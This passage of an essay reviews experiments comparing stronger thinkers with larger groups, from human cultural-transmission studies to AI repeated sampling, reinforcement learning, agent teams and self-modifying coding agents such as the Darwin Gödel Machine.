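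### Improvement without understanding

Henrich's manioc example suggests that groups can find solutions that none of their members understand. In 2019 Derex and colleagues tested this in Lille with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Each of its four spokes had a weight that participants could place in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Each participant had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five.

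In the 14 chains that passed on only this information, the average final speed rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first participants to 146 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154. After their attempts, participants predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first participants got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, so understanding apparently had not improved along with the wheels.

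In 14 other chains, participants could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved at a similar rate. People who inherited a theory about how far the weights should be from the centre learned more about that but less about the wheel's balance, and the reverse was true for those who inherited a theory about balance. Both groups mostly tried wheels that fitted their inherited theory. Culture can therefore narrow a search as well as extend it, even when the theory is partly right.

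A team in Lyon, led by François Osiurak, later ran its own version of the wheel experiment and concluded that technical reasoning matters after all. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version in Gothenburg, with 90 participants in 18 chains, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). The wheels got faster in all three versions. In Gothenburg, the written theories also improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were unrelated to either the quality of the theories or the speed of the wheels.

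Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. This undermines the claim that the wheels improved without any gain in understanding, but not the finding that people can get close to the best design through small changes over several generations.

The wheel is an easy case for this kind of search because every possible arrangement was available from the start and participants only had to choose among them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that understanding matters more when circumstances change, because someone who doesn't know why a technique works can't tell how to adapt it. People who know only the manioc recipe would not know which steps to keep for a different root. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* found signs in a basket-making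 experiment that participants relied on causal reasoning, both to make their first baskets and to improve them.

### Better searchers against more searchers

Derex and Boyd's 2015 experiment comes closer to varying the thinker. Each player had 45 minutes in a game about building a totem pole. Players began with six resources and could combine up to four at a time, which gave 209 possible combinations at the start. Successful combinations produced new items, such as tools, that players could use in further combinations. Even the simplest totem required at least eight discoveries. Some players worked alone, and others in groups of six who could see one another's discoveries and how to make them. Simple programs, or bots, that chose combinations at random also played, both alone and in groups.

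| Average score | Alone | In a group of six |
|---|---|---|
| Bots searching at random | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

Working in a group roughly doubled the bots' scores but multiplied the human scores by eight. A person working alone did better than the average bot in a group of six. So the benefit of working in a group depended heavily on how well its members searched. People recognised promising combinations and learned what to try next from other people's successes, while the bots could only add new items to a random search.

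Enough bots might still have matched people at the simplest part of the task. Among people working alone, 18 per cent built a totem. No bot working alone did, but about one in 25,000 of the bots in groups did. On that measure, it took about 4,500 bots to match one person. More complex totems needed longer series of discoveries, so matching a person at those would presumably take far more bots.

This is the best laboratory evidence in this literature that a better thinker can matter more than a larger group. But a random bot searches far worse than any animal, and the human players had a lifetime of cultural knowledge, such as that an axe can cut down a tree. Derex and Boyd expected a smaller gap on tasks where everyday intuitions about objects are less useful.

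Another problem with comparing people alone to people in groups was that six people together had six times as much working time. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, therefore ran the totem game with 570 participants and compared them after equal total time. Some worked alone in four 25-minute sessions on different days. Others formed chains of four, in which each person had one session and inherited the previous person's recipes. Others worked at the same time in groups of two or four.

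The people who worked alone for four sessions did best, scoring about 285 points more than the chains after 100 minutes of total working time. They got faster at remaking items they had already discovered, which took them only 3.2 minutes of the last session. The fourth person in a chain inherited fewer items but spent 8.7 minutes remaking them. Groups also lost time because their members often tried the same things. In groups of four, only 34 per cent of the combinations a player tried were new to the group, compared with 45 per cent in pairs.

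So knowledge is more useful to a mind that has built it up than to one that inherits a record of it. New members of a chain did not inherit earlier players' practice or memory of failed attempts. This supports part of the argument that a human lifetime limits discovery. Derex and colleagues cite models in which progress stalls because people spend all their time learning what earlier generations knew. In the experiment, new members of a chain spent 20 per cent of a session catching up in the second generation and 35 per cent in the fourth.

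But the winners had ordinary human brains, and their lead came from continuity and practice. A group of four also finishes 100 person-minutes of work in 25 minutes, and many real problems are too large for one person to solve in a lifetime.

### Whether clever members make a clever group

If a group's ability depends mostly on how its members work together, improving the members may add little. Anita Woolley and colleagues seemed to find this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They observed 699 people working in groups of two to five on tasks that included brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiating over limited resources.

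Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, as individuals do on the parts of an intelligence test. In the first study, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation between groups. Across both studies, this factor correlated at only 0.15 with the average intelligence of the members, and at 0.26 with their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking did worse.

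Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, the members' individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the effect that Woolley and colleagues had reported. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed published data in the same year and judged the evidence for a general group factor weak.

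In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The dispute is still open, although the larger dataset favours Woolley's side. Whichever side is right, the studies cover differences within the normal human range and tasks that take minutes or hours. Good organisation might matter more than ability among people of similar ability and still not make up for a much larger difference between minds.

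### The missing experiment

To separate the effects of brains from those of culture, researchers would need to observe what two populations with different brains but the same starting knowledge discovered over many generations. Nobody has done this. The experiments on groups vary size, contact or the information that people pass on, but all the participants have human brains and years of education, and each "generation" lasts less than an hour.

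Raising an ape in a human family comes closer in one respect, because it gives a different brain a similar culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son. Gua learned to drink from a cup and respond to spoken commands, but never learned to speak. This is good evidence that human culture needs a suitable brain, which Henrich also believes. But it isn't evidence about what a population of chimpanzees with human tools and teachers might discover over centuries, or what people might discover with better brains.

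Biologists can alter primate brains directly, but only within narrow ethical limits. In 2020 a team in Germany and Japan gave marmoset fetuses a gene found only in humans, which enlarged the neocortex and gave it folds that marmosets normally lack. The team ended the pregnancies, partly because nobody could predict how the animals would behave.

In a paper excerpted in Lewis's *Breadth of Humanity* (2025), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that animal cultures can also accumulate improvements and pass them on accurately, and that human culture is unusual because it is open-ended. If they are right, accumulation alone does not explain human success, and something about human minds may determine what a culture can accumulate. A different kind of mind might then support a culture that can accumulate a different range of improvements. No existing population of animals or people can test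 this, but AI researchers can at least run a small version of the test by replacing one model with another while keeping the tools, records and instructions the same.

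## Experiments comparing a stronger AI model with many copies of a weaker one

Researchers can replace the model inside an AI system and keep everything else the same, so any consistent difference in results comes from the model. They can also run as many exact copies of either model as they can pay for. Neither is possible with people, who cannot exchange brains and bring different memories to every task.

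Copies of a model give different answers because the model chooses its words partly at random, but they share most of their biases, as Trammell pointed out. A more varied group of weak models might therefore succeed where a thousand copies of one weak model all fail.

A stronger model may have a different design from the weaker one, such as more weights or a better architecture, or it may have the same design but be trained on more text or more problems. Extra training belongs to the memetic channel that Genewein and colleagues describe, so it tests the claim less directly than a new design does.

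### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. If a strong model solves a problem half the time and a weak one solves it once in 100 attempts, 69 copies of the weak model have the same chance of solving it as one attempt by the strong model. If the weak model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it takes about 6,900 copies. If it never succeeds, no number of copies is enough. On a test with one problem that the weak model solves once in 100 attempts and one that it can't solve, its pass@k rises from 0.5 per cent with one attempt to about 32 per cent with 100, and can't exceed 50 per cent however many attempts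 it makes.

Someone also has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. If 100 attempts at a calculation produce the correct answer once and the same wrong answer 30 times, a majority vote will select the wrong answer, but a program that can check answers will find the correct one.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much it matters whether answers can be checked. They gave a model with 8 billion weights up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. They also tried choosing answers without a checker, using majority voting and a second model that scored the answers. Over the same range, the biggest improvement with these methods was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent of problems answered correctly.

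Checkers make mistakes too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a test of fixing real software faults, had checks that could give different results for the same solution. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often than those from weaker models, and adding AI judges can make things worse if the judges share blind spots.

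### What many attempts achieved

On SWE-bench Lite, a model that solved 15.9 per cent of problems with one attempt solved 56 per cent with 250 attempts, more than the 43 per cent that the best system at the time solved with one. With five attempts, the model also solved more problems than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models of 2024, each did with one, for less than a third of the cost. All of these models are now far out of date, but the results show that enough copies of a weaker model can beat a stronger one when a program can check the answers.

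Brown and colleagues also found that, for models of the same family, graphs of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts had similar shapes but started at different points. A smaller model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of a larger model's attempts to solve as many problems. Growth models rely on this kind of ratio between quality and quantity, although the finding covers only a modest range of models and tasks.

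They then gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights, the same amount of computing power, so the smaller one could make more attempts. The smaller model solved more problems on three of the four tests. On the fourth, a set of programming competition problems called CodeContests, the larger model almost always did better.

### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, which they called *emergent*, were absent in smaller language models and appeared in larger ones, often abruptly. If a small model truly lacks an ability, extra copies of it won't help with tasks that require that ability.

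Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets each digit right independently. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent. A chart of whole answers shows a jump, although accuracy on each digit improved steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred with two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

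Later work supports parts of both views. Shengding Hu and colleagues used huge numbers of attempts to measure success rates too small for ordinary tests to detect, and found that small models were already improving before the apparent jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models do no better than chance until they predict text well enough, even with smoother scoring.

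When comparing a stronger model with many copies of a weaker one, the weaker model's chance of success matters more than whether a jump in ability is real. The chance of getting a whole chain of reasoning right falls exponentially with its length, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the "Multiplicative Barrier". Suppose one model gets 99 per cent of steps right and another gets 90 per cent. On a task with 100 steps, the better model succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and the weaker one needs about 17,000 attempts to have the same chance. On a task with 500 steps, the better model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, but the weaker one would need about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> attempts to match it, which is too many to be practical.

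If someone can check each step, however, the weaker model can repeat only the steps it gets wrong, and it finishes the 100-step task after about 111 single-step attempts. Many copies can therefore replace a better model on long tasks if the work divides into parts that people or programs can check separately.

### Whether reinforcement learning widens what a model can solve

Developers train many recent models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Afterwards the model usually does much better with a single attempt. It may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just succeed more often at problems it could already solve occasionally.

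Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models, called *base models*, overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a closer comparison on a competition test, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

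Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of them. The training apparently made good solutions easier to find without adding new ones.

Training on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. The trained model did clearly better than its base model at every number of attempts. So a weaker model can learn to solve new problems without a change to its design, provided it learns from a stronger one.

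#### Replies to the finding

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that training does enable a model to solve new problems, but that losses on other problems hide these gains. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts on average, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)<sup>256</sup>, or about one in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, but it can make the model try fewer approaches to other problems. They tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

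Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training to concentrate on problems the model had not yet solved. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, this raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of only three problems on a 30-problem test. On three larger tests, pass@256 rose by at most 0.4 points.

Another weakness of standard reinforcement learning is that the model learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing when they all fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fix. Models received a teacher's solutions to 20 hard problems in each of three rounds, then continued with reinforcement learning. Their average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the base models, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training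 can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but the missing ideas came from outside the model.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports another experiment, in which rewarding partial progress raised the frequency of a rare behaviour from about 0.5 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, where rewarding only complete success had failed. But at 0.5 per cent, the original model already had a 72 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 256 attempts. By the standard that Yue and colleagues used, the original model could probably already produce the behaviour.

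The broadest recent comparison, Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), largely supports their finding. It compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, on mathematics and physics. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or answering correctly more often. Solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5 per cent of these cases held up after more attempts or a closer reading. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised one model's score with a single attempt by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

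In other experiments, however, training enabled models to solve problems that they had failed in many attempts before. In *AuXSpec* (2026), models had to write precise, computer-checkable descriptions of what programs should do. On a set of 300 problems, with up to 256 attempts at each, the trained model solved 33 that its starting model did not, and the starting model solved only one that the trained model did not. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that as a model practised office tasks, the share of tasks it failed in all 32 attempts fell from 9.3 to 1.9 per cent, although most of its improvement came from succeeding more often at tasks it could already do.

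*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. In experiments with small models, reinforcement learning could fail even when a model had mastered every component skill, because the model never happened to combine them into a complete solution during practice. A few examples of how to combine the skills were enough for training to start working. Whether reinforcement learning helps a model solve problems it couldn't solve before may therefore depend on what the model can already do and how often it happens to find a complete solution.

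#### Tasks with many steps

Most of the evidence that training doesn't give models new abilities comes from problems that a model answers in one go. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied tasks in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again, such as writing code and testing it. On these tasks, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew.

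The trained models' individual actions were no better on average. When Zhu and colleagues put both versions of a model in the same situation in a programming task, the trained one chose the better action in only 46.8 per cent of cases. But when they inserted a mistake just beforehand, it chose the better action in 67.3 per cent of cases. After such a mistake, it completed the task 38.5 per cent of the time, against 22.9 per cent for the base model. The training had mainly taught it to recover from errors, which requires enough remaining turns, so its advantage shrank or disappeared when turns were tightly limited.

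Each of the trained model's actions was fairly likely under the base model, but the whole sequence was very unlikely. For successful runs on a test of command-line tasks, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities was about 228, or a factor of about 10<sup>99</sup>. That factor is for one exact text, and many other texts would also complete the task, so it isn't the number of attempts the base model would need to succeed. But it shows how small differences can accumulate over a long task until repeated attempts become impractical.

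### Teams of agents

Teams of AI agents are more like human groups than independent copies are, because they can divide up a task, exchange messages and check one another's work, while independent copies cannot learn from one another's attempts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. The others had a coordinator, discussion between all members, or both. Kim and colleagues kept the tools and instructions the same across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, and matched the total number of rounds of work.

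| Task | One agent's average score | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

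The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best teams in financial analysis scored 63.1 per cent. Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In the planning task, agents had to make objects in the game Minecraft, and each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and make the object in three turns. Teams split this short job into pieces and used up their budget on messages. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already scored above about 45 per cent.

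The teams had the same number of rounds but used 1.6 to 6.2 times as much text, which makes their losses more striking and their gains less impressive. The results for software-fixing and command-line tasks are less certain because each combination attempted only 20 problems.

#### Comparisons with equal computing power

A team of five agents should at least beat five independent attempts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) checked whether teams in nine published studies met standards of this kind. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than repeated sampling or a single agent with a matched budget. Teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these their advantage disappeared when they were compared with repeated sampling instead.

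One of the nine studies shows how this happens. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time. A simple vote on five agents' initial answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time, but after the agents debated, this fell to 71.5 per cent. The improvement over a single attempt therefore came from having five answers rather than from the debate.

Other comparisons had similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same amount of text for thinking. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that small models did worse when they criticised and rewrote their answers than when they used the same amount of text to make more attempts.

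One reason for this, proved in *PACE*, is that messages between agents cannot add information if every agent starts with the same information. Discussion can still help them think, but so can more attempts or a longer chain of reasoning. Teams have more to gain when their members hold different evidence, or when there is too much material for one agent to use well.

These studies mostly compare a team with a single copy of the same model, so they measure how much extra copies add but don't test whether enough copies could match a better model. Today's agents may also work poorly together, and better organisation could improve their joint results, as it did for the human groups in the remedy experiment.

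### Where extra copies found nothing

Brown and colleagues gave eight models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each programming problem in CodeContests, and none of the models solved any. Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, solved 7.1 per cent of the problems with the same number of attempts. Gemma-2B could therefore solve problems that the Pythia models could not solve with any number of copies tested, but this was probably not because it had a better design. The largest Pythia model is larger than Gemma-2B, with 12 billion weights, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the whole family failed because it was trained on less code.

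A much stronger model gave a similar result on harder mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI models. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported giving OpenAI's GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten randomly chosen problems that it had failed in every earlier run. GPT-5 still solved none of them, after a total of 132 attempts at each. That result is compatible with a success rate of about 2 per cent on a given problem, so a few hundred more attempts might have solved some of them.

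Around the same time, a more powerful version of the model, GPT-5 Pro, attempted the 48 hardest problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved one problem in both of its runs that no other model had solved. This suggests that GPT-5 Pro can solve problems the other models cannot, but does not establish it, because the other models had not made thousands of attempts at that problem.

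Stronger models have therefore outperformed the tested numbers of weaker copies on contest programming and perhaps on the hardest mathematics problems. They also have a growing advantage on long tasks where nobody can check the intermediate steps. On shorter problems with a reliable checker, extra copies of the weaker model have often been enough to match the stronger one.

People made most of the improvements in these comparisons. They designed the stronger models and chose the training data and methods. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small changes, and only a few to breakthroughs. Reinforcement learning comes closest to self-improvement because the model learns from its own attempts. But people still chose the problems and the training method, and the model's architecture stayed fixed.

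## Experiments with programs that rewrite their own code

People built most of the stronger models in those comparisons. Other researchers have written programs that edit their own code, test the result and continue from the versions that work. This process is closer to the loop that Good and Yudkowsky described, although each working program still leaves part of the searcher fixed.

### The Gödel machine

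In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own search code. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and a formula for how much future success is worth after accounting for the computing resources used. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a routine that searches for proofs. This routine looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now is worth more than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the program makes the change.

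The machine can rewrite almost any part of itself. It can replace its problem-solving method, speed up its proof routine, or add theorems to its axioms. It can even change its formula for success, if it can prove that the new formula is better under the old one. Schmidhuber also let it extend its hardware. A machine expected to run for 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building a faster computer.

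If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite, so a valid proof must show that making the current rewrite is better than waiting. Schmidhuber used this to prove that every change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its way of searching for proofs.

The requirement for a proof makes the design impractical. By Gödel's theorem, some useful changes may have no proof, and a real machine could run out of time before finding a proof that does exist. Some cases are easy, such as showing that a routine that runs twice as fast will save time. But *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI programmer. Whether the tool helps depends on how developers trained the underlying model and on which tasks it gets, and nobody has axioms from which to prove that it will help. Engineers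 routinely adopt unproven changes after trying them out, despite Schmidhuber's argument that people can't do much either when no proof of a benefit exists.

### Testing instead of proof

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible version of the Gödel machine until language models could act as agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, a language model plus a Python scaffold, and repeats five steps.

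1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, and then more if it does well.
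5. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The selection rule gives weak versions a real chance of becoming parents. A version that solves 20 per cent of tasks and has no offspring is about as likely to be chosen as one that solves 50 per cent and has nine or ten. The main run cost about $22,000 and produced 80 versions in about two weeks, so its generation time was measured in hours.

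The agent could rewrite only its scaffold. It could not change the model's weights, the archive, the selection rule, the instructions for proposing improvements, or the tests. Rewriting the scaffold changes the substrate, but only shallowly, because most of the reasoning happens in the model, both when the agent solves a task and when it edits itself. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this for later work because of the cost.

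The agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that people have confirmed are solvable, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
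|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every change, the system still achieved about 60 per cent of the full improvement on both tests. That part of the gain did not depend on self-modification, since the agent doing the editing never got better.

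The rest of the gain may well come from self-modification. In the full system, 51 per cent of new versions could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the starting agent did all the editing, which suggests that later versions edited more carefully. But the full run cost more than twice as much as each comparison run, at about $10,000, so extra computing may explain some of its lead. On Polyglot, the lead was only five tasks out of 50, although three runs of the full system gave similar scores.

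Removing the archive hurt performance far more than removing self-modification. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench version had scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only its top scorer would have discarded them. The human groups in the remedy game similarly got stuck because they all followed whichever path was ahead. Here too, the organisation of the search, which people had designed, made the largest difference.

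### Changes that human engineers would recognise

The improvements that led to the best agents are easy to understand:

- The starting agent could only view or overwrite a whole file. Later versions could view a chosen range of lines and replace a single passage.
- If an attempted fix changed nothing, or changed only the test files, the agent discarded it and tried again, up to three times.
- The agent made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.
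- On later attempts, the agent took its earlier ones into account.

Human engineers had already made several of these changes. In October 2024, Anthropic released an editing tool with line ranges and text replacement, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's later code used the same names for these functions. The model may have remembered them. Brown and colleagues had studied the method of making several attempts and choosing among them, which raises scores by using more computing. The better agents generally cost more to run.

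The scores don't suggest a difference in what the agents can solve either. On the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, the best self-modified agent solved 50 per cent and OpenHands, an agent that people designed around the same model, solved 51 per cent. On Polyglot, the self-modified agent far outscored Aider, a popular agent that people had developed for over a year. But Zhang and colleagues allowed only one try, while Polyglot's public leaderboard allows a second after agents receive the test results.

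Some of the changes also helped with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the self-modified one solved 59.5 per cent. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the best Polyglot agent two other models, it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point. They also note that stronger models have since allowed people to use simpler scaffolds on such tests. Some of the system's discoveries therefore worked around weaknesses in a 2024 model that developers later reduced by training better models.

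### A better system or a better improver

An agent that writes better code is not necessarily better at improving itself. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, distinguishes the two by defining *positive recursive gain*. A system achieves this gain when it helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger improvement with the same resources. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue across generations, with the same evaluator and the same way of counting work.

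Suppose agent A uses 100 hours of computing to produce agent B, which solves five more tasks than A. If B needs only 80 hours to produce an agent that solves another five, there is positive recursive gain. If B needs 120 hours, there is none, although B is the better programmer.

B could still be a better improver than A. Perhaps A would have needed 150 hours to improve on B by the same amount. In that case B is better at the job, but the job's difficulty has grown more than B's ability. In growth models, researchers likewise become better while ideas become harder to find. Experimenters can therefore test whether the next step takes less time than the last, or whether the new improver beats the old one from the same starting point.

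Recursive gain does not require unfamiliar ideas. One of Sunehag's examples is a program that looks up words in an unsorted catalogue. As it searches, it sorts the entries into groups and keeps the groups, so each round takes less work than the one before. This meets the definition of recursive gain for several rounds. But every word was in the catalogue from the start, and anyone could have found it by reading all the entries.

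Improvements of a fixed size also cannot keep taking fewer steps forever. If the first takes 1,000 steps, the number can fall at most 999 times, because each fall is at least one step and no improvement can take fewer than one. After that, the gains can continue only if the improvements get larger.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), chooses parent agents by estimating how well their whole line of descendants will perform, because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to this. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task.

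### Programs that rewrite the improvement procedure

Self-improvement in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on programming skill, so an agent that gets better at programming tasks should also get better at improving itself. But an agent would not get better at editing its code by learning to write better poems. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program that could rewrite both. They kept the model's weights and the tests fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents.

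On Polyglot, this system improved about as much as the original. The effect of rewriting the improver was clearer on the other tasks. In one, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted particular AI papers. In another, they wrote reward functions, which are formulas that score how well a learning robot is doing.

| Median score on new tasks | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
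| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Improver stays fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Program that can rewrite its improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero in the first column because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the rise there is less impressive than it looks. The system's lead over the version that people had adapted was not statistically significant. However, the system made for itself the kind of changes that people had to make to the older one.

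The robot test also gave a small example of escaping a local optimum. Agents practised by writing reward functions that made a four-legged robot walk, and then had to write one that raised its body as high as possible. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often made the robot stand tall, while those from the newer system almost always made it jump, which works better. An engineer might easily have had the same idea, but a better search should produce this kind of change in approach.

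Zhang and colleagues then tested the improvers directly by freezing each one, giving it a weak agent for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and letting it create up to 50 new versions. An improver's score was the gain from the starting agent to the best new one. The original improver's median gain was zero, and improvers from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine did little better. Improvers that had developed on paper decisions and robot rewards achieved large gains, although they had never worked on mathematics grading. Nearly all the benefit came from the improver itself, not from the task-solving code that came with it.

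This is good evidence that the system became better at making improvements, although the original version was easy to improve on. The useful changes included a lasting memory and a record of how each version had performed. Human researchers already use notebooks and results tables for these purposes, so the system improved its method of research by rediscovering parts of the human one.

### How long the gains last

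Some newer systems also update the model's weights. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes one called MetaRSI-v1, which can change its training data, its scaffold, its model and the policies that govern those changes. In a controlled comparison, two copies started from the same system with the same budget, but only one had an updated improver. That copy gained 7.2 points in the second round of improvement, while the other gained 4.9. Over five rounds, their total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points, respectively.

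The updated improver was therefore about a quarter better than the old one over the whole run, not counting the resources used to update it. But the gains shrank from term to term in both copies. If each term used similar resources and a point is equally valuable throughout, this is not recursive self-improvement by Sunehag's standard. It resembles the case where B is a better improver than A but still needs more time for its next step.

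Another comparison found no clear advantage. AIDE² is a system in which an outer agent rewrites an inner agent that does machine-learning research. Its developers took one of the research agents it had produced and gave it the outer agent's job. After three runs of 50 steps each, the new improver scored about 0.780 and the original about 0.782. In this small test, skill at research did not carry over into greater skill at improving a research agent.

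Liu and colleagues conclude that such results apply to particular settings and do not show that improvement can accelerate indefinitely. Five terms are too few to reveal a long-run trend, but they do show that a program can improve its own improver while its progress slows down.

### The evaluation problem

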